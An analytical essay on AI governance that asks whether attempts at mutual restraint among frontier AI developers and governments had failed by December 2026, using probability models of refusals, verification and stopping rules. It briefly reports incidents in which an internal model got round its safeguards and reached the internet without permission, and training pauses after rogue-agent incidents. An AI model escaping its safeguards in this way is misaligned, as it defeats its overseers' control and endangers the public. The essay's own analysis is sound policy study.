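A public appeal is not a serious attempt at restraint, because it gives no particular rival any terms to accept. Nor is an agreement that doesn't limit the speed of development. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police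 yourselves." The companies' compliance with this accord will show how well they police themselves, but hardly anything about whether they would accept a limit on speed.

A broken agreement may show that a rival is unreliable, or only that the agreement made cheating too attractive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the benefits of more capable AI go mainly to its developers while everyone shares the danger, so a country may cheat even when political support for an agreement is strong. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible agreements by how much the first side to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. If a party broke an agreement that gave defectors a large head start, the others could try again with an agreement that gave them a smaller one.

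The finding that no acceptable agreement exists is the hardest to support, because it covers offers that nobody has made. Repeated refusals support it only if there is also reason to expect that every other offer would fail. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests several such reasons. No world authority can enforce an agreement, developers can train models covertly, and nobody may know which abilities are dangerous until a model has them. Leaders may also see defeat in the race as certain and immediate, but an AI catastrophe as only a future possibility.

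These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't prove that agreement is impossible. Washington and Moscow also had no authority above them when they reached agreement in 1963, and better inspection could make covert training harder. Katzke and Futerman think the main barrier is a lack of political will, not technical limits.

The collapse of talks on AI as a whole would be little evidence that a narrower ban on superintelligence would fail. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control is least likely to succeed when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when the technology is used throughout the economy. AI in general meets both conditions. A project to build superintelligence might meet neither, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would depend on its product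 yet. However, a ban on such projects would also become harder to verify if developers learned to train superintelligence across many smaller sites.

Whether equally capable countries can sustain an agreement may depend on how long a lead a cheat would need for its breakout to be decisive, which nobody knows. In Gan's model, they can sustain one only if that lead is long enough. If a few weeks were enough to win, even the fastest inspections might be too slow.

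### What a refusal can mean

A rival that turns down an offer may be unwilling, mistrustful or unable. An unwilling rival would race even if it knew everyone else would stop, perhaps because it thinks the danger is imaginary.

A mistrustful rival would stop if it believed that the others would. Its mistrust can have ordinary causes. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a share offering only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A Chinese developer that turned Anthropic down because of the filing might still be willing to stop if a more trusted party proposed it.

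A rival may want to accept an offer of restraint but be unable to. An American company might refuse on its lawyers' advice because of the legal obstacles Amodei mentioned, and a Chinese developer cannot make promises on behalf of the Chinese government.

A refusal tells these cases apart only if some kinds of rival are more likely to refuse than others. Suppose that a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be unwilling or mistrustful, and proposes a pause that neither side can check. An unwilling rival would refuse 90% of the time. A mistrustful one would refuse 80% of the time, because it couldn't tell whether the developer had really stopped. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the chance that the rival is unwilling from 50% to only 53%:

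0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

Now suppose that the developer offers a pause that inspectors check on both sides, and that either side can end if the other cheats. An unwilling rival still refuses 90% of the time, but a mistrustful one refuses only 20% of the time. A refusal now raises the chance of unwillingness to 82%:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82

How much a refusal proves depends on the quality of the offer. Repeating a poor offer adds little evidence. Even if each refusal counted as fresh evidence, it would take thirteen refusals of the offer without checks to prove as much as one refusal of the offer with checks. And they wouldn't all count, since a rival that refuses once for lack of checks will probably refuse again for the same reason.

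Two observers can still disagree after the same refusal if they started with different opinions. One who began 80% sure that the rival was merely mistrustful would end up 53% sure that it was unwilling, while one who began 80% sure that it was unwilling would end up 95% sure.

A checked offer also doesn't distinguish unwilling rivals from unable ones. Suppose that willing, unwilling and unable rivals are equally likely, and that unwilling and unable rivals both refuse 90% of the time. After a refusal, there is a 45% chance that the rival is unwilling and a 45% chance that it is unable. The developer should then try to remove the obstacle, for example by obtaining an antitrust waiver or by approaching the rival's government as well. If an unable rival would refuse this new offer only 20% of the time, a second refusal would raise the chance that the rival is unwilling to 79%.

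Nobody can measure these percentages for a real developer, but they show why each new offer should remove a reason for refusing the last one.

A rival that keeps racing is even harder to interpret. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two rational firms may race forever because they mistrust each other, and an outsider would see the same race if both were fanatics.

Even a lack of news may mislead a developer about whether its rival has stopped. Suppose the developer thinks it 50% likely that the rival has just stopped, and that news of a stop takes two months on average to arrive, with the random delays that Fudenberg and Koh assume. The chance that the rival has stopped is still 27% after two months without news, and 12% after four.

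### A checklist

Outsiders can't see motives, so they have to judge an attempt by what they can observe:

- *Written terms.* An offer should state what each side would limit, for how long, who would check and what would end the arrangement. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has a full text with a detailed commentary. A nonprofit's draft is not an offer from a government, but it gives governments something to start from.
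- *Reciprocal inspection.* The proposer should open its own sites on the same terms. If it wants to inspect only its rival, it is asking the rival to bear the whole risk of leaks.
- *Costs to the proposer.* The same draft treaty acknowledges that it could cost the United States its lead, leak sensitive information, and hurt industry and financial markets. A proposer that accepted such costs would be hard to accuse of posturing. But the cost has to be part of the offer. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic for several weeks, after incidents involving rogue agents. Neither company was offering its rivals a deal, so the pauses are evidence of caution and not of an attempt at agreement.
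- *Several channels and mediators.* A rival may ignore a competitor's chief executive but listen to its own scientists or to a third government. A mediator can also carry an offer that neither side wants to make in public. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could carry an offer, but somebody still has to make one.
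- *The rival's reasons and counter-offers.* The proposer should record the rival's objection, meet it if possible, and ask again. A rival that makes a counter-offer probably has terms it would accept. One that finds a new objection whenever the proposer meets the last one is probably unwilling.
- *Confirmed breaches.* If the parties reach an agreement and one of them seems to break it, the record should show what the text forbade, what the party did, which checks found it and how the party explained it.

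Effort on one part of an attempt at restraint can't always make up for a gap in another. Twenty meetings about an offer that no mistrustful rival could accept provide very little evidence about whether the rival is willing to agree to restraint.

### False alarms and secret evidence

Evidence of a breach needs special care, because a false alarm can end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any month that a rival is cheating, and a monthly check catches a cheating rival 60% of the time but wrongly flags an honest one 2% of the time. If the check raises an alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is only 23%, because honest months are much more common. A second alarm from an independent method of the same accuracy raises that chance to 90%.

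The two methods must be independent, though. If both measure a data centre's electricity use, a rush of new customers could look like a secret training run on both. Over a three-year pause, a single check with this error rate would also have a 52% chance of falsely flagging an honest rival at least once. An agreement therefore needs a routine way to investigate an alarm before anyone resumes racing.

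Governments often can't publish their best evidence without revealing how they obtained it, as with the Russian cruise missile. This is a serious weakness when the accuser wants to leave the agreement anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a rival has cheated. An inspector with nothing to gain would report a breach 90% of the time if there was one and 3% of the time if there wasn't, so its report would raise the chance to 77%. An accuser that wanted to leave might report a real breach just as often but also report one 30% of the time when there wasn't any, so its report would raise the chance to only 25%.

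The accuser could regain some credibility by showing the evidence in confidence to experts it did not choose. It could also publish the date, the place and the amount of computing power involved, so that other countries could check the claim themselves.

### Who should decide, and by what rules?

Every developer has something to gain by declaring failure early, because it could then train its next model, please its investors and blame somebody else. Karpf noted that when Amodei proposed pacing, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. A developer's announcement that talks have failed should therefore count as weak evidence. An admission by the developer with the most to gain from racing that its rival made a fair offer should count for much more.

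Governments are not neutral either, since they compete. The Toda Peace Institute wants a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Under its proposal, the United Nations would work with regional organisations and independent assessors. Beijing would be more likely to trust such a body than a group of democracies, but the body might act slowly, and a great power could ignore its findings. It would probably be better at establishing facts, such as who offered what and what inspectors found, than at deciding how governments should respond.

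Developers and governments could also agree before talks begin on what would count as failure. A developer would then find it harder to lower the standard once it had a powerful new model ready to train. Its rival would know what to do, and by when, to keep the talks going. People would have more reason to accept the result, because those who wrote the criteria did not know who would benefit from them.

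However, a party can satisfy fixed criteria without making a real attempt at restraint. If the rules require three written offers and six months of talks, a developer that wants to race can make three bad offers and wait. A cheat can use a precise definition of a breach to work out how far it can go, and a fixed deadline rewards a side that gains from stalling. Criteria can also become outdated. A rule that defines a breach by the size of a data centre would be useless if developers learned to spread training across many small ones.

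It seems best to settle in advance who will judge whether restraint has failed, when they will review the evidence, and what a serious offer of restraint must contain, but to let the judges decide what a refusal means. The most useful minimum requirement is that the offer include checks on both sides. An insincere developer would hesitate to make such an offer just for show, because its rival might accept.

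### When is another attempt worth making?

Walzer said of diplomacy before a war that there is always another meeting to hold. The same applies to attempts at restraint between AI developers, so it is useful to treat exhaustion as a stopping rule, under which the parties keep trying as long as the benefits of the next attempt outweigh its drawbacks.

Suppose that another three months of talks have a 10% chance of producing an agreement that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%. The attempt is worth two percentage points of risk:

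0.10 × (30 − 10) = 2

If the catastrophe were human extinction, this would be worth more than 160 million lives on average. But waiting may add to the risk, for example if a developer holds back during the talks and a less careful rival takes the lead. The attempt is worth making if waiting adds one percentage point of risk, but if it adds three, the chance of success would have to be above 15%.

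Each failed attempt also makes the next one seem less likely to succeed. Suppose again that the rival is equally likely to be mistrustful or unwilling. Suppose also that three months of talks lead to an agreement 40% of the time with a mistrustful rival (settling the details is harder than accepting an offer in principle) and never with an unwilling one.

| Attempt | Chance that the rival is mistrustful | Chance of success | Value in percentage points of risk |
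|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Second | 38% | 15% | 3.0 |
| Third | 26% | 11% | 2.1 |
| Fourth | 18% | 7% | 1.4 |
| Fifth | 11% | 5% | 0.9 |

The developer should give up after the third attempt if each wait adds two points of risk, but should make a fourth if it adds only one. The parties should reopen the talks if a new leader, a frightening accident or a better method of inspection raises the odds of success again.

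Delay can also reduce what an agreement would achieve. If developers built more dangerous systems in the meantime, an agreement might cut the risk only from 30% to 20%, so a 10% chance of getting it would lower the expected risk by one percentage point instead of two. Computing power would also grow, which in Gan's model leaves less time to respond to a breakout. Both are reasons to start with a strong offer instead of slowly improving a weak one.

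But a developer can end its own restraint without leaving the talks. Another attempt at an agreement would then require little more than the negotiators' time and the disclosure of some secrets. If these drawbacks were as bad as a tenth of a percentage point of added risk, the attempt would be worth making with any chance of success above 0.5%. So it may make sense for a developer to end its restraint long before it gives up on negotiating.

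However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that when one side races during talks, the other is more likely to conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible.

### What would failure justify?

If nobody has made a serious attempt at restraint, the remedy is to make one. If an offer has been refused once, the remedy is to make a better offer. A confirmed breach would justify the other developers in suspending the promises they made in return until the violator complied. If no acceptable agreement exists, a developer no longer has to hold back in the hope of getting one, at least until circumstances change.

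Even after restraint had failed, a developer might be allowed only to return to its earlier pace, with its safety tests still in place. American labour law sets a similar limit on employers when bargaining with a union reaches an impasse.

The failure of restraint does not by itself justify racing, because a developer's best response still depends on the risk of catastrophe and the value of each outcome. Suppose a rival is certain to race, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it races alone and 30% if the developer joins it. If victory is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, and two racers split the value of victory equally, joining is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Holding back is worth 0.8 times the value of losing without a catastrophe, so it is better if losing that way is worth more than about 0.44.

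People who think defeat would be much worse than that have a serious case for racing. If the rival is going to build the system anyway, most of the danger will exist whatever the developer does, and racing at least lowers the chance that the rival will dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, concede that if nations can't cooperate and AGI would let its owner dominate the others, racing seems to be one of the few ways a country can protect itself. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern it, and Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build it first.

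A rival's refusal to sign does not make a dangerous system safer for the people who build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is certain to race whatever happens, so they take no position on how to respond to one. A country can also slow a rival without trying to outrun it. Mowshowitz supports three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass for this purpose (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), and agrees with him that America's advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions.

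Some people would hold back even if defeat were certain. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman, who cite his remark, call this position extreme and do not rely on it, but anyone who shares it would refuse to join a race that added even slightly to the risk of extinction.

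## How do the attempts made by December 2026 measure up?

In the twelve weeks after the heads of four American labs endorsed pacing, Anthropic delayed a training run, though no accident had prompted it. No two labs agreed on a speed. The governments and companies also reached agreements in those weeks about inspection and communication, which are easily mistaken for restraint.

### One company slows down a little

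Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, lists what Anthropic had begun to do by itself. He calls the steps experiments and not permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*:

- *A training delay.* Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January at the earliest.
- *A 14-day wait.* For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security staff may use it at once.
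- *A pause in releases.* The company will hold back new frontier models from general release until its tools for detecting misuse improve.
- *A transfer of staff.* Dozens of technical staff have already left the main capability teams for safety and security work. More than 100 others are following, including several senior leaders.
- *Better security.* Anthropic has restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

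The training delay probably requires the largest sacrifice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls it "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of restraint than the training pauses that followed accidents in September.

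Investors did not treat the delay as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares had slipped below their $83 offering price the week before, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Other news may have moved the price. But if markets reward a short delay, the delay is weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than its length suggests. The delay also did not satisfy Anthropic's critics. According to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, who were once its closest allies.

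### What is a two-week wait worth?

The 14-day wait is the first limit that a leading developer has put on its own use of AI to build AI. Its effect depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose that research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. While a company waits *w* days, its researchers carry on with the old model, so the wait delays progress by

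*w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Length of wait | New model makes research 1.2 times as fast | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days lost | 7 days lost | 10.5 days lost |
| 60 days | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| 90 days | 15 | 45 | 67.5 |

A waiting period therefore slows research only a little while AI contributes little to it, and slows it more as self-improvement speeds up. That makes it a sensible kind of rule, but two weeks is very short. Amodei himself recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen the period. The AI Futures Project's similar rule would allow companies to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

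In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost too small to discuss. He supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its own AI. The world would gain 84 days even if all progress halted during each wait, or 42 days by the formula above if each model doubled the pace of research. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

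Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days is right for everyone, and Anthropic is willing to do 14 days on its own. The difference roughly measures how much further he would go if the law also bound his rivals. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller can learn from that difference and still accept his caution about going first.

### Can outsiders confirm the slowdown?

Anthropic has at least let in outside evaluators who could check on it. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such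 as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are better than those METR had for its study of Anthropic's research speed.

SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes there that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them. It says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture, whose business is helping companies use AI, will have to show that it can meet that condition.

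In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it inspects, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. The terms Anthropic published a month after the essay give METR more freedom to publish, but METR is still there at Anthropic's invitation.

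Six people with access to internal tools could probably tell whether a pretraining run had begun. They could also check whether staff were using a new model for forbidden research during its first 14 days, but this would be harder because safety researchers would be using the same model. But METR's published estimate of Anthropic's pace is based on work that ended in October, before the delay, so the public has mainly Anthropic's word for the delay itself.

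Even a confirmed delay in pretraining would not prove that capability had stopped rising, because reinforcement learning can keep improving existing models. Moving staff out of the reinforcement learning team makes such improvement less likely, and so does the delay that The Straits Times reports in the full internal use of one frontier model. To confirm a real slowdown, an evaluator would have to check pretraining, reinforcement learning staffing and internal use.

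### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September in response to an accident in which an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These limits would change over time.

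OpenAI also kept releasing products. On 29 September, the day it signed a safety accord at the White House, it unveiled several designed to make AI more persistent and independent, Basu reports. In mid-November it released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A release adds to the pressure on other developers, but it does not show that a company is training its next model as fast as it can, since the work on the released product may have been finished earlier.

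Altman promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. It is unclear whether any of them yet work inside OpenAI on terms like METR's.

Google DeepMind is harder to judge. Hassabis said Amodei's direction was correct, and Sundar Pichai, the head of its parent company, Alphabet, signed the White House accord. Neither act commits Google DeepMind to slowing down.

### Sacks's dare

On the night of the September endorsements, David Sacks wrote that if the companies believed their own warnings, they should pace themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop", Berkowitz reports.

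Anthropic had already argued in June that one lab pausing alone would achieve little and that a useful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs" to agree (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). OpenAI wrote the same month that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

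Anthropic's steps in November show that both sides were partly right. A company can slow down somewhat without anyone's permission, as Sacks said. But Anthropic stopped far short of what its chief executive recommends for the industry, as one would expect if going further alone would harm the company too much. Sacks's test cannot establish motive, because a company seeking rules that hurt its competitors and a company afraid to stop alone would both ask for a law that binds everyone.

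Some people agree with Sacks about acting alone, though they take the danger far more seriously than he does. They include Häggström, and they want OpenAI and Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against this position, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have replied to him.

### What the White House Accord requires

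Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The one-page document says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. It calls for four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. It looks for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that its models do not break into systems.
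2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. Outside auditors or evaluators examine the company.
4. Independent members of the board oversee it.

The third layer could matter for a later agreement on speed. Anthropic had promised on its own to admit evaluators, and now five rival developers have accepted some form of outside examination. (Nvidia, the sixth signatory, mainly sells them chips.) But the Accord does not limit training, releases or the use of AI to build AI. Each company is responsible for its own models, so none has promised the others anything.

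There is also no obvious penalty for ignoring the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding". It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which suggests he thought the job was done.

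Congress has not filled the gap. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development has not become law, and Lotz notes that the states have led AI regulation so far. Amodei's second essay outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government or licensed testers could block both training and release. He also wants embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and capability thresholds that no company may cross without matching gains in safety.

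Unlike many in the industry, he opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and he says that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness (Mowshowitz quotes both passages). These positions somewhat weaken the charge of regulatory capture, since a company seeking friendly rules would usually want a single regulator and protection from lawsuits. The balance of power in Washington was about to change after the November elections, so his outline may get consideration it could not have had in September.

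### Beijing, Washington and London

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Washington in late September. The White House announced that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, but Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

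Through a channel of this kind, a government that saw something suspicious could ask about it before responding. That could prevent a false alarm from turning into a crisis, but it does not slow AI developers down.

Xi said that AI must develop under human control. He also spoke of a shared responsibility to advance human development and called for stronger communication between the two countries (The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026)). His words are compatible with a limit on self-improving AI, since a system that designed its successors without human involvement would hardly be under human control, but also with racing as fast as possible under the Communist Party's supervision. An American proposal to limit development would help show which he meant, but reports of the summit describe no such offer from either side.

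A week later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). This was not a Chinese refusal. It resembles the American decision in 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb without asking the Soviet Union.

Britain may be able to put forward an offer that neither the United States nor China wants to make first. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. As described, it would not limit the speed of AI development either, though independent checks would make a limit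 easier to add. It may also come late, since Amodei's September warning about the internet gave a period of six to twelve months, which ends during Britain's presidency.

### The checklist, item by item

| Condition | Between American developers | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| **Written terms** | Unmet. Essays propose limits, but no company has sent its rivals a text to sign | Unmet |
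| **Reciprocal inspection** | Partly met. Anthropic has opened its doors, and the others have promised some outside examination | Unmet |
| **Costs to the proposer** | Partly met. Anthropic's delay is costly but not part of an offer | Unmet |
| **Several channels and mediators** | Unknown in private. In public, essays and one White House meeting | Partly met. The incident channel exists on paper, and Britain has volunteered |
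| **Reasons and counter-offers** | Partly met. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on pretraining loss, and Anthropic published objections | Unmet, since there is no offer to answer |
| **Confirmed breaches** | Does not apply, because there is no agreed limit | Does not apply |

The exchange over pretraining loss is the closest any two developers have come to bargaining in public. It resembled the opening round of a negotiation, but neither company proposed a number that both should accept or said what it would give up if the other agreed.

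### Failed, or barely begun?

People who say that restraint has already failed can point out that conditions were favourable. In September, after a run of alarming incidents, the heads of the leading labs agreed in public that they should slow down, and voters and legislators were worried too. If developers would ever restrain themselves, one might have expected it then. The results after twelve weeks were one six-week delay, one two-week wait and an accord that did not limit the pace of development. The president, who was in the best position to bind the companies and approach China, declined to do either. Meanwhile, the one outside team that measured the pace of progress inside a leading lab found that it had roughly doubled, which makes it risky to wait for a better moment.

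Attempts at restraint have arguably barely begun. No government or company has proposed to a rival a limit with checks on both sides, so no rival has turned one down. Amodei's essays are addressed to the whole world, which makes them little better as evidence of an attempt than Georgia's accusations against Russia were. Anthropic announced its delay only days ago, METR's team has had its new access for under two months, and the new Congress has not yet met.

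This second case fits the evidence better, especially for the United States and China. It is not reassuring, because people could have said the same after the 2023 open letter, and a race can finish while attempts to stop it are still at an early stage.

The evidence does support a narrower claim of failure, that publicly endorsing a slowdown without setting terms has not produced one across the frontier that outsiders can confirm. The next test comes in January, when Anthropic must decide whether to start training. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind have matched its delay by then, or offered terms for a longer one, going first will have achieved something. If they have used the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic will have a stronger argument against going first again.
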